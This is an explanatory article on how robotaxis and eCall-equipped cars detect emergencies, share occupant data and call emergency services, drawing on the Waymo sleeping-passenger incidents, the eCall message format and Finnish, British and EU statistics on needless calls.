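# How Autonomous Vehicles Use Occupants' Data and Contact Emergency Services: Ethics, Safety and Limits

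## What do vehicles decide about personal data and emergency calls?

Cars and taxis increasingly carry sensors that can detect a crash or an unresponsive occupant (a passenger or driver), along with a mobile connection to people who can send help. This equipment creates two kinds of decision. The first is whether to contact an emergency call centre, the public centre that answers 112, 911 or 999 calls. The second is what sensor data about occupants the company keeps, which employees may see it, and who outside the company receives it.

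Both decisions are easiest to see in a robotaxi, a taxi that carries passengers with no human driver on board. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle in place of a person, steers and brakes. It doesn't do the other parts of a taxi driver's job, such as shaking a sleeping passenger by the shoulder.

In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep while riding a robotaxi home late at night in Los Angeles. The car belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A remote assistant (an employee or contractor who advises the vehicle or speaks to its occupants from elsewhere, without driving it) tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. He woke unharmed when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended. *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*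 (2026), by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, describes the incident.

### The steps of a decision

An emergency call involves several steps, which different people and machines can take. Sensing means gathering signals, such as cabin video, the state of a seat belt or silence after a question. Inference means concluding from those signals that the person is, for example, asleep, drunk or unconscious. A person or machine then decides whether to call. The call releases data, including at least the car's location and the fact that somebody inside is not answering. The emergency services then decide what response to send.

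In Kasendar's case, the assistant inferred on thin evidence that something might be wrong, because he would not stir. The assistant decided to call 911 and released whatever 911 learned about him, and Los Angeles firefighters responded. It is less clear who or what did the sensing, because the article does not explain what drew the assistant's attention to that car. It also does not report what the assistant told 911.

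Software probably singled out Kasendar's car before any employee turned to it. Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a company blog post from February 2026, reports that about 70 Remote Assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the automated driving system and do not watch vehicles continuously. A separate team, Rider Support, talks to riders, but the post does not give its size. That team seems to work in a similar way, judging by the passenger safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which the company filed with California's regulator. Its agents respond when a rider contacts them, or contact the rider themselves when the vehicle's diagnostics indicate a need, such as unbuckled seat belts.

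Accounts of a birth in the back seat of a San Francisco Waymo in December 2025 leave the same gap. The Los Angeles Times, relying on NBC News, reports that the vehicle detected "unusual activity" and that the remote assistant then called to check on the rider and contacted 911. The Western Journal's *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California*, a second-hand account from a conservative news site, says the support team detected the activity, and adds that Alphabet declined to explain how anyone knew it was unusual. Both accounts say Waymo's support team called 911, but they disagree on whether the vehicle or the team noticed the activity.

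Summaries can lose the distinction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders*, states that unresponsive passengers prompted "AI systems to call 911". The OECD labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as its official view. Other parts of the entry fit poorly with the claim, since they classify the AI system's task as event or anomaly detection and refer to "operational protocols leading to emergency calls". A second entry, *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Cause Emergency Disruptions and Traffic Chaos* (2026), covers overlapping events but doesn't identify who called. Bloomberg's account is more reliable on this point because its reporters spoke to the rider and it is consistent with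 Waymo's own filing.

### Four arrangements

"The vehicle decided to call" can therefore describe several arrangements, depending on who or what settles the question.

The occupant may decide whether to call for help. A Waymo rider can dial 911 from the company's app. A passenger of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can press an emergency call button, which reaches a company representative who contacts first responders as necessary. Waymo told the car news site Jalopnik, in *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, that a 911 call through its app also sends an urgent notification to Rider Support. This arrangement is already in use and follows the rider's wishes more closely than any other, but it can't help a rider who has passed out.

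Robotaxi companies rely on an employee to get help for that rider. Under Waymo's safety plan, Rider Support agents who learn of or observe a medical event call 911 if emergency services are needed. The company also has an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States and trained to coordinate with emergency responders. Kasendar's call and the call about the San Francisco birth are examples of this reliance on employees.

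Companies often use "remote assistance" more narrowly, to mean advice to the driving system. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written on behalf of a driverless trucking company, cites an industry guideline that allows remote staff to offer information or advice but not to perform the driving task. Waymo makes a narrow exception for Event Response agents, who can move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance, for instance to get it off a freeway lane. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wrote to seven companies about these workers in February 2026, said the industry's reliance on them had been largely unknown to the public until then. These limits on driving matter little for emergency calls, because although the driving system can reject a remote assistant's advice about the road, nothing in Waymo's plan lets it block a call to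 911.

A fixed rule can also trigger the call, without anyone deciding at the time. The usual example is eCall, which private cars across the European Union now use. It calls the emergency number automatically after a severe enough crash, or when someone presses a button.

Waymo's documents differ on whether staff always contact emergency services after a collision or first judge whether anyone needs them. *Fully autonomous FAQs* tells riders that if Waymo detects a collision, it will speak to them, send roadside help and contact emergency services. Under the safety plan, staff ask about injuries and contact 911 if someone needs emergency medical help. The plan is probably closer to what staff do, because it is a regulatory filing and is more specific.

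Kasendar's case is also borderline. The Los Angeles Times reports that company protocols often require remote assistants to call 911 when a passenger does not respond. If such a protocol applied that night, the assistant made the call, but whoever wrote the protocol had largely made the decision.

California requires and reviews a passenger safety plan from every company that charges fares for driverless rides. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's latest plan on 14 August 2026. Each plan must explain, among other things, how the company will respond to unsafe scenarios inside and outside the vehicle, and how passengers can contact it and get a timely answer. The list of required contents sets no threshold for calling 911 and does not mention data about passengers, so the company largely decides how to handle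 both.

Finally, learned software, which derives its criteria from examples rather than from rules somebody wrote down, could determine whether to call 911. Such a program might analyse cabin video, classify a slumped rider as unconscious rather than asleep, and place the call without involving an employee. The OECD entry, read literally, describes something like this. In Waymo's plan, however, onboard software detects a potential collision and notifies staff, who check on the riders. There is no good evidence that Waymo or Zoox lets learned software place the call. Such software may well do some of the sensing and inference, and it may have flagged the San Francisco birth, but Alphabet refused to elaborate, so this is a guess.

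The meaning of an occupant's silence also depends on the kind of vehicle. In a private car, the silent person may be the driver, and the car can then endanger everyone near it. A robotaxi passenger can fall asleep without endangering anyone because the automated system is driving, so silence alone is weak evidence of an emergency. But the robotaxi company has cameras in the cabin and staff who can speak to the passenger, while the owner of a private car may have neither.

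### Why the two decisions belong together

A needless call is a call to emergency services when the situation required no emergency response. A missed emergency is a real emergency for which the vehicle made no call or called too late. The call in Kasendar's case turned out to be needless, although an assistant with only silence to go on could hardly have known that. If his heart had stopped, the same call at the same moment would have counted as a missed emergency, because someone in cardiac arrest needs help within minutes and nearly an hour passed between the end of his trip and the opening of the door.

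Better information about the rider's body could reduce both errors. Austin's dispatchers treat an incident as a potential heart attack if the remote assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, according to Roger Patterson, a commander with the county's emergency medical service quoted in the Los Angeles Times. A sensor that reliably detected breathing might allow a smaller response or make the call unnecessary, but a taxi company would then be measuring the breathing of many people who were well. At some point, people will have to choose between sending fewer fire crews to sleeping passengers and having less surveillance of the cabin.

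Waymo's plan lists helping in an emergency as only one use of its cabin cameras. The others are checking that cars are clean, finding lost items, checking that riders follow the rules, and improving products and services. In May 2026 the company also described to the California Public Utilities Commission how it detects minors travelling without an adult and intervenes. Riders may accept a camera in case of a rare medical emergency, but Waymo also uses it for these other purposes on ordinary trips.

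When a company calls 911 about a rider, it discloses some of what it knows to a public authority, possibly the police, including where the rider is, at what hour and in what condition. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reported on two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from a driverless taxi when Waymo disabled it and alerted police. Under the safety plan, if Rider Support observes potentially criminal behaviour during a trip, it ends the trip so that the car can pull over safely, and calls 911. Rider Support also calls 911 for a rider who has collapsed.

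### Who is affected

Kasendar, the rider, did not mind. He paid no more than the original $8 fare, and he told reporters that the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. But the strangers who found him discovered only a healthy man asleep after a party. A rider whom firefighters find drunk, or who wanted to keep the journey private, might feel differently.

Other passengers have agreed to less than the account holder, who can review Waymo's terms and privacy policy while setting up the account. They do not go through that process, yet they sit in front of the same cameras. For riders with teen accounts, which Waymo does not offer in California, *What to do after a collision* says the company may also contact a parent or guardian after an incident.

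Decisions about data and emergency calls also involve bystanders. In one incident that Jalopnik describes, pedestrians blocked a woman's robotaxi, and when she called the support line, the operator had already seen the situation through the car's cameras. The pedestrians had no contract with the company that was watching them. Bystanders may also have to decide whether to call emergency services, since Waymo tells witnesses to a collision to call 911 immediately if anyone is injured.

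The people with perhaps the most at stake are those elsewhere who need an ambulance while a crew is checking on a sleeping passenger. Austin recorded 99 calls about such passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and Patterson told the city council in April 2026 that these calls are "very resource-heavy".

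## How does a vehicle detect an emergency and call for help?

eCall is the best-documented way for a vehicle to call for help, because European law and technical standards set out most of its steps. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) has required it in new types of car and light van since 31 March 2018. An eCall is a call to 112 that sends a short data message and opens a voice link between the vehicle and an emergency call centre. The system can detect a severe crash, but other sensors are needed to detect that the driver has fainted or that somebody has left a child on the back seat. Robotaxi companies also use signals of their own, but they publish much less about them.

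### From the crash to the voice link

The law requires an automatic call after a "severe accident" detected by sensors or processors in the vehicle, but it sets no numerical threshold for severity. Maas (2022), in *eCall Additional Data Concept Triggering Incident*, a bulletin for the car safety rating programme Euro NCAP, notes that the standards leave the decision logic to the manufacturer. Two makes of car could therefore respond differently to the same moderate crash. *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025), a review for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, gives the typical triggers as a collision severe enough to set off an airbag and a sudden change in the vehicle, such as the fuel pump shutting off.

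Regulators check whether cars call for help after severe crashes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/79* (2017) requires a car to call automatically after standard frontal and side crash tests. In a separate test, engineers mount the eCall parts on a sled and change its speed by about 70 km/h, with a peak deceleration of 65 to 77 times gravity. The equipment must still send a message afterwards, with the time correct to within 60 seconds and the position to within 150 metres. Neither test includes a rollover or a rear impact, so passing is only indirect evidence that the car would call after either.

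An occupant can also start an eCall with a button, usually labelled SOS. People press it to report crashes they have witnessed or to ask for medical help, and some press it by accident. If a driver has a heart attack at the wheel, the button is the only part of eCall that helps, and someone has to be able to reach it.

The original system then places a 112 call over a 2G or 3G network. *Next-Generation Pan-European eCall* (Gellens and Tschofenig, 2017), an internet standard for the newer version, also describes this older sequence. The car marks the call with a flag that also indicates whether a sensor or a person started it. The mobile operator uses the flag to route the call to a centre that can handle eCalls. Once the call connects, a modem in the car sends the data as sound over the voice channel.

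Speech and data share that channel, so the car disconnects its loudspeakers and microphones while it sends the message and reconnects them afterwards. The European Commission requires a test of this step in a car just after its crash test. One engineer sits in the crashed car and another at the receiving end, and they read set sentences to each other to check that they can understand each other.

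The centre's equipment acknowledges the message and can request a new one during the call, for instance if the call-taker suspects that the vehicle has moved. If nobody speaks, the call-taker still has the car's location. If the line drops, the call-taker can ring back, because the eCall system has its own telephone number.

### The minimum set of data

The message, called the minimum set of data, is limited to 140 bytes. ETSI's *MSDASN1Module*, a machine-readable definition from the European telecommunications standards body, lists the fields in the message's first two versions. The format has since reached version 3, which begins with the same fields, according to Standardland's *ČSN EN 15722* (2022), a Czech summary of the 2020 standard. The table follows ETSI's definition.

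| Field | Content | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | Edition of the message format | Always in the first byte, so that the centre's system can decode the rest |
| Message identifier | Number of this message within the call | Starts at 1 and rises each time the car resends on request |
| Control | Automatic or manual call; test or emergency; trusted or doubtful position; type of vehicle | A trusted position has 95% confidence of lying within 150 metres |
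| Vehicle identification number | Manufacturer, vehicle type, model year, plant and serial number | 17 characters |
| Energy storage | Petrol, diesel, natural gas, liquid propane gas, large battery or hydrogen | One yes-or-no entry for each; a hybrid can have several |
| Time | Moment of the incident | Seconds since the start of 1970; 0 means failure |
| Location | Latitude and longitude | Thousandths of an arc-second, with a reserved value for "unknown" |
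| Direction | Direction of travel | Steps of 2° clockwise from magnetic north; 255 means unknown |
| Two earlier locations (optional) | Where the vehicle was shortly before | Offsets in steps of roughly 3 metres |
| Number of passengers (optional) | Minimum known number of fastened seat belts | 255, or no entry, if the car has no information |
| Additional data (optional) | Extra block in a registered format | An identifier shows the centre how to decode it |

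The car sends its position and direction as compact whole numbers. At latitude 48°18′1.20″ north, it is 173,881.2 arc-seconds from the equator and sends 173,881,200, the same distance in thousandths of an arc-second. Direction is counted in steps of two degrees, so a car heading due east, at 90°, sends 45. On a motorway, the direction and the two earlier positions can help an ambulance crew choose the right carriageway. Firefighters can check the energy entry for a high-voltage battery or a hydrogen tank, although ETSI cautions that the entry may be wrong if someone has converted the vehicle to another fuel.

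The message contains no information about injuries, and its count of fastened seat belts is only a rough guide to how many people are in the car. Some passengers may not be wearing belts, and a belt may be fastened for another reason, such as to hold luggage.

Rescuers may also see less than the car sends. In the United Kingdom, the telecoms company BT answers emergency calls and passes them to the police, fire, ambulance or coastguard service. Reed found that BT converts the car's message into an older format that holds only some of its fields. When the call goes to a service other than the police, BT phones the police to have them look up the vehicle identification number, which means reading all 17 characters aloud. Five of the nine emergency control room staff who replied to Reed's survey said they did not see eCall data in their systems. Nine replies from about 1,100 people are too few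 to establish a rate, but they are consistent with Reed's findings about the equipment.

### Calls through a private service centre

Some manufacturers use third-party eCall, in which the car sends the same data and opens the voice link to a private service centre. Staff there decide whether to involve the public emergency centre. They can filter out false alarms, such as an accidental press of the button or a car hitting a speed bump too fast, before they reach 112. The manufacturer gains data about incidents and a chance to sell other services, but an injured occupant faces an extra conversation before anyone sends an ambulance.

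The length of this delay depends partly on how the private centre forwards the data. Under the European standard, the centre should send it electronically, and Reed describes one large provider that does this in more than 12 European countries. In the United Kingdom, the provider's staff read the data aloud to a BT call-taker, who has to take it down correctly. BT is working on an automatic link but has set no delivery date.

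An emergency service could also search in the wrong place if it looks up the location of the telephone number attached to the call. If the private centre has not received the car's number, BT has to transfer the call under the centre's number instead. A direct eCall avoids this problem because the car makes the call itself.

The European Parliament and Council allow the private system only as an addition to the public 112 system. Only one of the two may be active at a time, the car must switch to 112 automatically if the private system does not work, and the owner must be able to choose 112 at any time. If the private system's usual mobile network has no coverage, the car can call 112 directly over any network in range. A weak connection is harder to handle than no connection, because the car may reach the private centre but lose part of the data or the call, leaving the centre with too little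 information to pass the call on.

### What next-generation eCall changes

Next-generation eCall works over 4G and 5G networks, which carry speech and data as internet traffic, so the car no longer has to convert its data into sound. It attaches the minimum set of data to the request that sets up the call. The data can therefore reach the centre before anyone speaks and need not interrupt the conversation. The centre acknowledges the data in its reply to that request.

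The call-taker can still request an update during the call, and the car is not expected to send one otherwise. If the car cannot provide a requested update, it returns a reason for the failure. Gellens and Tschofenig also address the risk that, during the changeover, older equipment along the route might reject a call because it does not recognise the attached data. The car therefore labels the data as optional, so the voice call can go through even if the data does not.

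Under European rules, new types of car and existing emergency call centres must support the new eCall system from 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *eCall (RP 2026)*, a planning document for standards. The centres must also keep accepting old-style eCalls as long as any 2G or 3G network runs in their country. Germany's three largest network operators launched the new service on 25 January 2026. Euro Security's *NG eCall* (2026), a trade press report on the launch, explains that calls fall back to the old system whenever the car or the centre lacks the new one.

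The operators promise a much faster voice link and suggest later additions such as live pictures from the car's cameras or, if occupants agree, their medical data. These additions are only possibilities, and the internet standard itself carries the same minimum set of data as before. The new network also won't make a car better at recognising an emergency unless the manufacturer changes the sensors or the trigger.

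### Estimating how badly people are hurt

An automatic eCall implies that a crash was severe enough to trigger it, but the basic message gives no further detail about its severity. Maas sets out an optional block of additional data that gives the side of the car that was hit, whether the car rolled over (if it has a sensor for that), and the change in speed, known as delta-v. Euro NCAP measures delta-v separately along the car's length and across its width, over the 250 milliseconds after the incident begins.

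The forward and sideways changes in speed combine by Pythagoras's theorem. A car that loses 40 km/h forwards and gains 9 km/h sideways has a total delta-v of √(40² + 9²), or 41 km/h. Their ratio also gives the direction of the force, which matters because a door puts much less crushable metal between the occupant and the other vehicle than a bonnet does.

The Euro NCAP block stops at these measurements. To turn them into a probability of serious injury, researchers commonly use logistic regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to the records of past crashes:

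p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b₀ + b₁ × delta-v + b₂ × side impact + b₃ × unbelted + b₄ × multiple impacts

Here p is the probability of serious injury, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Side impact, unbelted and multiple impacts each equal 1 if true and 0 if not. The coefficients b₀ to b₄ weight the inputs, and a fuller model might add the occupant's age. The formula gives a probability between 0 and 1 for any value of z.

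The following coefficients are invented to show the arithmetic and don't estimate real crash risk: b₀ is −6, b₁ is 0.08 per km/h and b₃ is 1.2. For a belted driver in the 41 km/h frontal crash, z is −6 + 0.08 × 41, or −2.72, and p is about 6%. Without the belt, z rises to −1.52 and p to about 18%. In this example, not wearing a belt multiplies the odds of serious injury by e^1.2, or about 3.3, at any speed.

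Any such estimate depends on its inputs, and eCall supplies some of them poorly. The seat-belt count does not show whether a particular person wore a belt. The Euro NCAP block describes only the impact that triggered the call, even if the call-taker requests an update, because that impact may have damaged the sensors. If a lorry hits the car harder a few seconds later, the estimate would still be based on the first collision.

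After a crash in Japan, a car connected to D-Call Net transmits its collision data, and software estimates the chance that an occupant has died or been seriously injured. The system sends the estimate to the fire service and to a hospital with a doctor-carrying helicopter. Hospital staff can then consider launching the helicopter before an ambulance crew has reported from the scene.

Such a service needs a threshold, which statistics alone can't determine. With the invented figures above, the service would call for a helicopter for both drivers at a threshold of 5%, but only for the driver without a belt at 10%. A lower threshold gets help to more badly hurt people but also sends more doctors to people with bruises. The right threshold depends on how many helicopters there are and who else might need them.

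### Unresponsive drivers and children left behind

A crash sensor reacts too late to help a driver who loses consciousness at 110 km/h. Some cars therefore monitor the driver, usually with an infrared camera that tracks the eyelids, gaze and head position. They may also check whether anyone is turning or touching the steering wheel. These signals are not enough for a diagnosis, because closed eyes and a slack grip are consistent with sleep, a faint, an epileptic seizure or very low blood sugar.

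Cars that can handle an unresponsive driver use staged escalation, a fixed sequence of steps. Designs differ, but the car typically starts with a light and a chime, moves on to louder warnings and perhaps a jolt of the brakes, and then slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Some models call for help only after stopping. The warnings help show whether the driver is tired or ill, because a tired driver will probably react to one of them, and a driver who sleeps through a jolt of the brakes is more likely to be ill. Stopping before calling deals first with the more immediate danger, a moving car that nobody is controlling.

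If the car then makes an automatic eCall, the basic data could mislead the call-taker. The control field shows whether the call was automatic or manual but not what caused it, so a driver who has had a stroke on the hard shoulder looks the same as a crash victim. The optional block from Maas would help because it allows the location of impact to be given as "none", meaning that working sensors found no impact and something else triggered the call.

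Detecting a child left in a parked car is a different problem, because the car is stationary and the child may be silent. The cheapest systems infer the child's presence from door use. If someone opened a rear door before the journey and nobody opened it afterwards, the car reminds the driver to check the back seat. This method can't distinguish a baby from shopping, and it misses a child who climbs into an empty car to play. Other systems detect the child directly, often with a small radar that picks up the chest movements of breathing, even under a blanket.

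The response is again staged. The car may warn the driver as the doors lock, then sound the horn, then message the owner's phone. Some designs also run the air conditioning or contact a service centre. Heat can kill a small child quickly, so there can't be long pauses between these steps. Radar can detect that something in the car is breathing, but not whether the child is in distress or the parent is two metres away paying for fuel.

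Euro NCAP gives credit in its safety ratings for driver monitoring and child detection, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to fit these systems. However, a good rating does not mean that the car will phone anyone. Warning the driver and calling 112 are separate functions, and buyers have to check for each.

### What a robotaxi can detect

A collision is the clearest sign of an emergency in a robotaxi, as in a private car. Waymo tells riders that the vehicle notifies its Support team, which reviews and confirms the crash. Meanwhile, the car may drive to a safer place to stop, depending on the severity of the crash. A car with direct eCall would already have contacted the public emergency centre by this point. Waymo's arrangement can prevent a 911 call over a harmless bump, but an unconscious rider depends on an employee responding promptly. Waymo also tells injured riders to call 911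 immediately.

A robotaxi may also crash while driving empty to its next passenger. The European Commission wants eCall to distinguish calls from empty vehicles from calls from occupied ones, because an operator who hears silence could not otherwise tell whether anyone was inside. International rules are still being updated. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R144* (2025) records a proposal from the Netherlands to adapt the United Nations regulation on emergency call systems to vehicles with automated driving systems and to exempt one subcategory of them. That version of the proposal has since been superseded.

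A passenger who does not get out is also easy to detect in principle. The company knows when the trip ended, and a door that stays shut or a belt that stays fastened suggests that someone is still inside. The company cannot tell from these signals why the person has stayed. Remote assistants can look through the cabin cameras and talk to the passenger through the speakers, but often they learn only that they cannot wake the person, as with Ditto Kasendar.

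When a woman gave birth in a San Francisco Waymo in December 2025, the vehicle reportedly detected a vaguer signal, "unusual activity", before a remote assistant checked on her. According to TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a reprint of the Bloomberg report, she was on her way to hospital, and hers was at least the second birth in a Waymo, after one in Phoenix.

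Nobody outside the company knows what "unusual activity" covers. The same article lists unusual activity detected by Waymo's support staff as one reason they may look at cabin footage. The signal could have been as crude as the woman unbuckling her seat belt, which Waymo's passenger safety plan gives as a reason for staff to contact a rider. Software trained to recognise distress could explain what happened equally well. The case shows that some signal led an employee to check on a woman in labour, but not that a Waymo can recognise labour or how many emergencies the same signal misses.

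Waymo and Zoox are clearer about who calls emergency services. At Waymo, the rider or an employee makes the call, and at Zoox, the employee who answers the emergency call button does. Zoox puts that button above the seats, on the screen and in the app, while Waymo riders can reach support staff through the tablet in the car. The Zoox spokesperson's account in TTNews covers only passengers who ask for help and doesn't explain what the company does when a passenger can't ask.

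### Fixed triggers and learned judgements

Engineers can test a fixed trigger directly by crashing a car into a barrier to see whether it calls for help, or shutting a door to see whether the reminder appears. But such a trigger covers only the events its designers had in mind. A crash sensor will not respond to a heart attack, a choking passenger or an assault, and a crash just below the threshold may still badly injure a frail occupant.

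Machine-learning software can respond to patterns that nobody explicitly programmed, such as an odd posture or sudden thrashing. But it needs examples to learn from, and a taxi company will have many hours of video of sleeping passengers and very little of passengers having strokes. It is also harder to test, because there is no standard test for detecting "unusual activity" comparable to a crash test. Neither Waymo nor Zoox has published how often its systems flag a healthy passenger or miss a sick one.

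Many systems combine learned software with fixed rules. In a driver monitoring system, learned software may classify the driver's eyes as closed based on the camera image, while a fixed timer determines when to sound the alarm. A mistake by the software then affects the timer. If sunglasses hide the eyes, for example, the timer may never start.

All of these methods could miss a stroke in the back seat of a robotaxi. The passenger may slump, close their eyes and go on breathing normally, so a camera and a breathing sensor would give the same readings as for sleep. The usual signs of a stroke are a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech, and checking for them generally requires the person to smile, lift both arms and talk. A remote assistant can ask for that over the speakers if the passenger wakes. If not, the assistant will hear only silence, as Kasendar's assistant did. A passenger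 who has a milder stroke and stays awake, confused and quiet, may not trigger a check by any system.

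## How often are automatic emergency calls needless, and do they save lives?

eCall leaves a better record of its errors than robotaxis do, because public call centres log each call and what they did about it. The most detailed analysis of such logs comes from Finland. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, found that four in five eCalls were needless and estimated that automatic calls had saved about one life in five years. Both figures are less certain than they look.

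### Needless calls in Finland

The researchers, at the Finnish research centre VTT, obtained the call centres' records of 81,200 events related to road accidents between 1 April 2021 and 10 September 2025. An event is one incident, which may prompt several calls. Of these, 19,886 included at least one eCall. The records gave the time of each call, whether a sensor or a person had started it, and how the call-taker classified it, but did not include recordings.

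| What started the eCall | Events | Needless | Share needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash sensor (automatic) | 2,905 | 1,607 | 55.3% |
| SOS button (manual) | 14,024 | 13,184 | 94.0% |
| Not recorded | 2,957 | 1,242 | 42.0% |
| All | 19,886 | 16,033 | 80.6% |

More than half of automatic calls were needless, but calls known to be automatic made up only a tenth of all needless calls. At least 82% of needless calls came from the button, so carmakers could prevent most of them by changing the button, without making cars less likely to call after a crash.

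The researchers also interviewed five dispatchers, who described new owners, children and tourists testing the button or pressing it by accident. Automatic calls came from minor bumps, from parked cars disturbed by snow ploughs, and from imported cars being loaded at freight terminals.

Some models call far more often than others. Three models, which the study does not name, accounted for 17% of all eCall events, with about 12,200 cars on Finnish roads between them. Among 695 cars of one model that entered use in 2021, there were 398 events, nearly all triggered with the button, so the button's position or design is a likely cause. Another model's 2019 cars made more automatic calls than manual ones, which suggests a problem with the sensors. Faults were harder to trace because the researchers had removed the vehicle identification numbers to protect personal data, so they could not tell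 whether many cars had called once or a few had called repeatedly.

### What the Finnish figure counts as needless

Mesimäki and colleagues counted an eCall as valid if it led to a dispatch or the call-taker classified it as a real emergency. They counted it as needless if the call-taker classified it as, for example, a request for advice, or if the record had no category. Of the 16,033 needless calls, 13,029 (81%) had no category. These include silent calls, dropped calls and data messages that arrived without a voice link, and some could in principle have come from people too badly hurt to speak.

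Call centres had marked 88.1% of the manual calls without a category as "groundless" and the other 11.9% as "handled". Half of the groundless calls lasted about 18 seconds or less, which fits somebody pressing the button by accident and quickly noticing. The handled calls had a median length of 48 seconds. Even if all the handled calls had been real emergencies, at least 83% of manual calls would still have been needless.

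Automatic calls without a category are more worrying than manual ones, because they can come from a car whose driver is unconscious and unable to press a button. Mesimäki and colleagues do not report the same check for these calls. The dispatchers said they pass a call on for a response if nobody in the car answers, so a call from a crash victim who couldn't speak should normally have been given a category. The calls without one therefore probably include few victims, although the dispatchers had no agreed rule for how long to keep trying to find out whether an emergency was real.

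The true share of needless calls could also be higher than 80.6%, because the researchers counted any call that led to a dispatch as valid, even if the crew arrived and found nothing wrong. The four rescue workers interviewed for the study said that almost all the eCalls they had encountered were false alarms.

Comparing eCall with ordinary phone calls about road accidents is unfair to eCall. Call-takers classified 99.9% of the other road accident events as valid, but someone who dials 112 by accident does not report a road accident, so the call never enters that group. A fairer benchmark is the 21% of all Finnish emergency calls in 2024 that were accidental, inappropriate or malicious. The restriction to road accidents may also have left out legitimate uses of the SOS button, such as pressing it because of a heart attack.

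### Why national rates differ

*10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), a report by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), gives figures from 15 countries that count both eCalls and false alarms. In 2024, call centres in these countries received 356,746 eCalls, of which 53,682 (15%) were for real emergencies. The share varied widely, from 1.7% of 15,626 eCalls in Portugal to all 18 in Malta.

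British eCalls appear to be more reliable. *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), the RAC Foundation's summary of Reed's review, reports that about three quarters of manual calls and one third of automatic calls in 2024 were false. It also estimates 230,000 false alarms since 2018, but only by applying the 2024 rate to all 350,000 calls made since 2018.

Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between Britain and Finland. According to Mesimäki and colleagues, the British method counted a call as false if the centre that first answered it did not pass it on to the emergency services. A call that was passed on counted as real even if a police control room dismissed it within a minute. In Finland, the same centre answers the call and decides whether to send anyone, so an equivalent call would have counted as needless. The balance between button and sensor calls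 can't explain the gap, because more than 85% of British eCalls in 2024 were manual, as were 83% of the Finnish ones whose origin is known.

Countries also differ in how many calls private service centres screen before passing them to the public centre, and in some the share is large. In Finland, very few of the calls that had gone through such a centre were needless. A country where private centres screen many calls will have a lower rate of false alarms at its public centre, even if its drivers press the button as carelessly as drivers elsewhere.

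The mix of cars also matters, since the car models in the Finnish data differ so much. In Ireland, Reed found a cluster of manual eCalls at a car dealership, where staff may have been demonstrating the button. He also recommends that carmakers keep privacy settings away from the eCall button, which suggests that some drivers have called the emergency services while trying to stop their car from sharing data.

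Malta's 18 calls are too few to judge its system. The larger countries' figures are more informative, but a ranking would partly reflect differences in how each country counts. A safer conclusion is that most eCalls are needless in almost every country that has reported a substantial number of them, and that the button is the main reason where records separate manual from automatic calls.

The number of eCalls is also growing. European call centres received 421,000 in 2021 and 658,000 in 2023, according to EENA. In Finland, the share of calls that were needless stayed roughly constant during the study, so more cars with eCall meant more needless calls.

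### Sleeping robotaxi passengers

There is much less data on robotaxis. Austin had 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital, according to Commander Patterson in TTNews, which would be about three people if that rate applies to the 99 calls.

Patterson probably made his comments to the city council about these calls at a joint committee meeting on 29 April 2026. The City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists him, with police and fire officers, as briefing councillors on first responders' encounters with autonomous vehicles.

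Some of the other 97% of calls may still have been needed, since a paramedic can treat low blood sugar on the spot and a patient can refuse to go to hospital. Austin's 3% should not be compared with Finland's 19% of valid calls, because the Finnish test counted any call that led to a dispatch as valid, while hospital transport is a stricter test. Under the Finnish test, a call would be valid even if the crew arrived to find the passenger only sleeping.

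The only figure for San Francisco comes from Austin officials, who said in a public meeting that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. San Francisco officials did not give Bloomberg any figures despite repeated requests, so it is unclear who counted the incidents or what qualified as one.

Robotaxi companies have not published a rate per trip. They do not release statistics on sleeping passengers or on emergencies during rides, according to TTNews. A count of calls means little without the number of trips. As a hypothetical example, if Austin's passengers took 99,000 trips in those nine months, one trip in 1,000 led to such a call, but if they took 990,000, the rate was one in 10,000. The true total matters a great deal for how Austin should plan. The time of day would matter too, since a service that carries many people home from bars at 2 a.m. will have more sleeping passengers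 than one that mostly carries commuters.

### What needless calls cost

Needless eCalls take up little of Finnish dispatchers' time. Mesimäki and colleagues found that calls lasted an average of 39.5 seconds in total per needless event, compared with 495 seconds per valid one. At that average, the 16,033 needless events took about 176 hours over nearly four and a half years, or 40 hours a year for the whole country. These durations may not include all the time dispatchers spend looking up the vehicle and making entries. The dispatchers did not yet consider needless eCalls a problem, although some worried about further growth.

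Needless calls take up more time when a crew is sent. If the call centre passes on an eCall and the rescue service can't rule out an emergency, it sends a unit, which stays occupied until it has found and checked the vehicle. One Finnish crew searched a busy city street for a car that was driving normally. In Austin, dispatchers may have to treat a sleeping occupant as a possible heart attack case, which ties up responders whom a real cardiac patient may need. Neither the Finnish study nor the Austin officials give the total crew hours spent on such calls.

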